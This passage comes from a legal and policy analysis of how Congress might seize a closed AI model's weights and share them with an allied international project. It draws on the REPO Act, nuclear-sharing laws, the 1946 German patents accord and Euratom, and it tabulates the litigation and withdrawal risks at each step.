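Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian state assets after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, including $4–5 billion in the United States. The United States wasn't fighting Russia, so the president couldn't use the clause that Bush had used. Congress passed a new law, the Rebuilding Economic Prosperity and Opportunity for Ukrainians (REPO) Act.

The act, reproduced in Weatherall, in *Introductory Note to the Rebuilding Economic Prosperity and Opportunity for Ukrainians Act*, is the best existing template for an AI handover because it covers every stage:

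1. The president certifies to Congress that a seizure is in the national interest and that he has coordinated with the other G7 countries.
2. After 30 days he can confiscate the assets. Title passes to the United States, but the government can use the money only to help Ukraine.
3. The money goes into a special fund, which can contribute to an international body that compensates or assists Ukraine.
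4. The secretary of state gives Congress 15 days' notice of each transfer, and Congress can pass a law to block it.
5. Anyone who wants to sue has 60 days, must go to the federal trial court in Washington and can raise only constitutional objections.

No court has ruled on a confiscation under the act because no president has carried one out. *US Congress Can Make Russia Pay for Its War Crimes* (Wilson, 2026) says the past two presidents have been reluctant to seize the assets. A law that only permits a handover may therefore never lead to one. The act's powers also expire in April 2029, and their purpose is narrow. In June 2026, senators proposed an amendment to let the fund help replace Ukraine's weapons (Office of Senator Whitehouse, 2026). An AI law written for safety research might also need an amendment before the project could use a seized model for anything else.

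The limits on lawsuits would be easier to challenge if the owner were an American company. They work against Russia partly because a foreign state has few rights under the US Constitution. A lab would have a strong constitutional claim to compensation, and courts would be reluctant to let a 60-day deadline bar it.

Russia has also responded through the courts. Most of the frozen money is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank €200 billion for blocking its assets, and in October a court rejected Euroclear's complaint, according to Kommersant's *Суд отклонил жалобу Euroclear на взыскание €200 млрд по иску ЦБ* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026) reports that the central bank has also asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to seize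 documents at Euroclear's headquarters. An international AI body could face similar court action if it received assets from a company with foreign owners and kept money or computers in those owners' countries.

### How governments have shared technology

#### The ban on sharing nuclear secrets

The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb when Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Under the act, officials could exchange information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries only after Congress declared that there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive uses.

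But the United States was also proposing at the United Nations that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities, and Congress planned for the case where other countries agreed. Under the act, any of its rules that conflicted with a later international arrangement, meaning a treaty or an agreement that Congress had approved, would lose their force. The negotiations failed, so nobody used the clause for this purpose.

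The U.S. Congress relaxed the ban in 1951 with *Public Law 235*, which let officials share some Restricted Data with other nations if the president approved, though not the design of weapons. The 1954 version of the act kept the clause about later arrangements, which is now in the U.S. Code's *Effect of international arrangements*. It also let the president join a group of nations in developing nonmilitary uses of atomic energy, under the U.S. Code's *International atomic pool*.

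An AI secrecy law should copy the clause about later arrangements. Congress could then protect the labs' research immediately and work out the details of sharing it once other countries had agreed to a project.

#### The German patents of 1946

After the Second World War the Allies again held thousands of German patents, and this time several countries shared them. The United States, Britain, France, Canada and other governments signed an accord in London in July 1946. They agreed to put patents that had been wholly German-owned in the public domain or license them free of charge to one another's citizens, according to the New Zealand Government's *International Accord on German Patents and Protocol* (1947). The accord came into force four months later, according to the U.S. State Department's *Accord on treatment of German-owned patents, signed at London, July 27, 1946*.

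No international body owned the patents. Each government dealt with the ones it had seized under its own law, and a central office circulated lists of the others among members. Other United Nations members and formerly neutral countries could join the accord until the end of 1946. A 1947 amendment, which Papers Past reproduces, limited one of the accord's rights to products made in countries where the accord applied.

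The US government could keep title to a model and license the project to use it. This would avoid many of the legal problems of an AI handover, and it would be easier to authorize and to end. The Allies had no secrets to protect because patents are public documents, but weights in the public domain would be available to every government and criminal group. Even a members-only licence would be risky if it came with copies of the weights.

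#### Know-how from a country's own companies

Britain and the United States also made an agreement about technology that belonged to their own citizens. Each government would procure the patents, information, designs and processes that the other requested for war production, and would pay its own citizens for them (FCDO 1946, from the British foreign ministry's treaty archive). The United States relied on the Lend-Lease Act of 1941, which let the president supply countries whose defence he considered vital to American security.

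This agreement is a closer precedent for an AI project than the German patents are, because the owners weren't enemies and it covered know-how as well as patents. Its payment rule would also work well for AI. The United States would compensate Anthropic, Britain would compensate its own companies, and the two governments wouldn't have to agree on what a model was worth. But each government promised to procure technology only "in so far as it may lawfully do so", so the agreement depended on powers that governments already had under domestic law.

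#### Euratom's ownership of nuclear material

Euratom shows that an international body can own something that companies use every day. Under its 1957 treaty, it owns the plutonium and enriched uranium in its members' civilian nuclear industries. Companies that lawfully hold the material can use and consume it indefinitely, as long as they accept inspections and other controls. These rules do not cover material for military use.

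A joint AI project could divide rights in the same way. The project would own the weights and decide who could copy or retrain them, while the lab would keep the right to sell access to the model. Because the lab would lose less, its government would owe it less compensation.

Euratom's ownership of nuclear material has also proved reversible. When Britain left Euratom, ownership of the material on its territory passed to the companies that had the right to use it. Inspectors can count uranium, which can't be copied. But if Britain left an AI project, the other members couldn't check that it had deleted every copy of the model's weights.

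### What other countries' laws would require

Handing seized AI assets to an international body would be simplest in Britain. A treaty alone doesn't let British ministers take or give away private property, but Parliament could authorise both in one Act. Ministers would normally also have to lay the project's founding treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The owners could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights.

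France's parliament would have to approve a treaty that committed public money or changed existing laws. The Constitutional Council held in 1986 that the state can't sell public property to private buyers for less than it is worth, which could matter if the project were a company with private shareholders. In Germany, parliament would need to approve the treaty by statute, and the expropriation law would have to set out why giving the property to an international body served the public good. Exporting the assets outside the EU might also require a licence under EU rules on technology with military uses.

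In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and the commerce ministry licenses exports of controlled technology. Officials would also have to clear any transfer of important data. If the national leadership wanted the handover, these steps would probably be formalities.

### One set of weights from seizure to sharing

Suppose Congress passes a law, modelled on the REPO Act, to take the weights of a closed Anthropic model and give them to a project of allied countries. The law also approves the project's founding agreement and waives the export and secrecy rules. The table shows what could still go wrong.

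| Step | What a lawsuit could do | What a later government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the law | Probably little, since officials haven't taken anything yet | Repeal it |
| The president certifies that the conditions are met and gives 30 days' notice | Block the seizure if the president has ignored a condition | Withdraw the certification |
| Officials copy the weights and take title | Order their return, but more likely award money | Return them and promise to delete the copies |
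| The project runs the model in a secure American data centre | Award money to the owners | Cut off the project's access |
| The project copies the weights to sites abroad | Award more money | Leave the project, but not get the copies back |

Anthropic would have its best chance of stopping the seizure in court during the 30 days' notice. If it waited until officials had the weights, a judge would probably consider money an adequate remedy. But the notice period would give employees time to delete the weights or send them abroad, so the law should forbid both from the day the president gives notice. A shorter period would reduce that risk, but a court might then find that the company had no fair chance to object.

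Few other people could sue. In *Edwards*, the trial court dismissed the House members' case because the canal treaty hadn't injured them personally, though the appeals court decided it on other grounds. Anthropic's shareholders might not be able to sue either, because of the AIG ruling.

Suing the project would be harder still. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that international organizations have the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments, which doesn't cover most commercial activities. Selling access to a model might count as commercial. But the founding agreement could give the project broader immunity, and the United States would be unlikely to set up an international body without protecting it from claims over assets the United States had contributed.

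A new president might end the arrangement much faster than a court could. When Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, the D.C. Circuit upheld his power to do so in *Goldwater v. Carter*, although a dissenting judge complained that the majority had tried to limit its ruling to that treaty. The Supreme Court threw out the case in 1979 without deciding whether he had that power. A president could therefore probably withdraw from a project whose treaty allowed members to leave. He couldn't repeal the handover law alone, but he could refuse to make further transfers if the law permitted them without requiring them.

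The other members would have reason to worry about this. In October 2026 the United States proposed that European countries unfreeze some Russian assets and move them into an arrangement that Washington would manage, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Washington wants Europe to unblock frozen Russian assets* (2026). Two and a half years earlier, Congress had said that such assets should be used to help Ukraine through a coordinated international effort.

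The founding agreement would have to balance these risks. If the weights stay in an American data centre, Congress or a court can still correct a mistake, but the other members depend on a government that might change its mind. If each member gets a copy, none of them can be shut out, but nobody can undo the handover or be sure that a member that leaves has stopped using the model. The project could store encrypted copies abroad and require several members to approve their use. That would protect the other members from a sudden American withdrawal, as long as the United States didn't hold the only key and they had enough chips to run the model.
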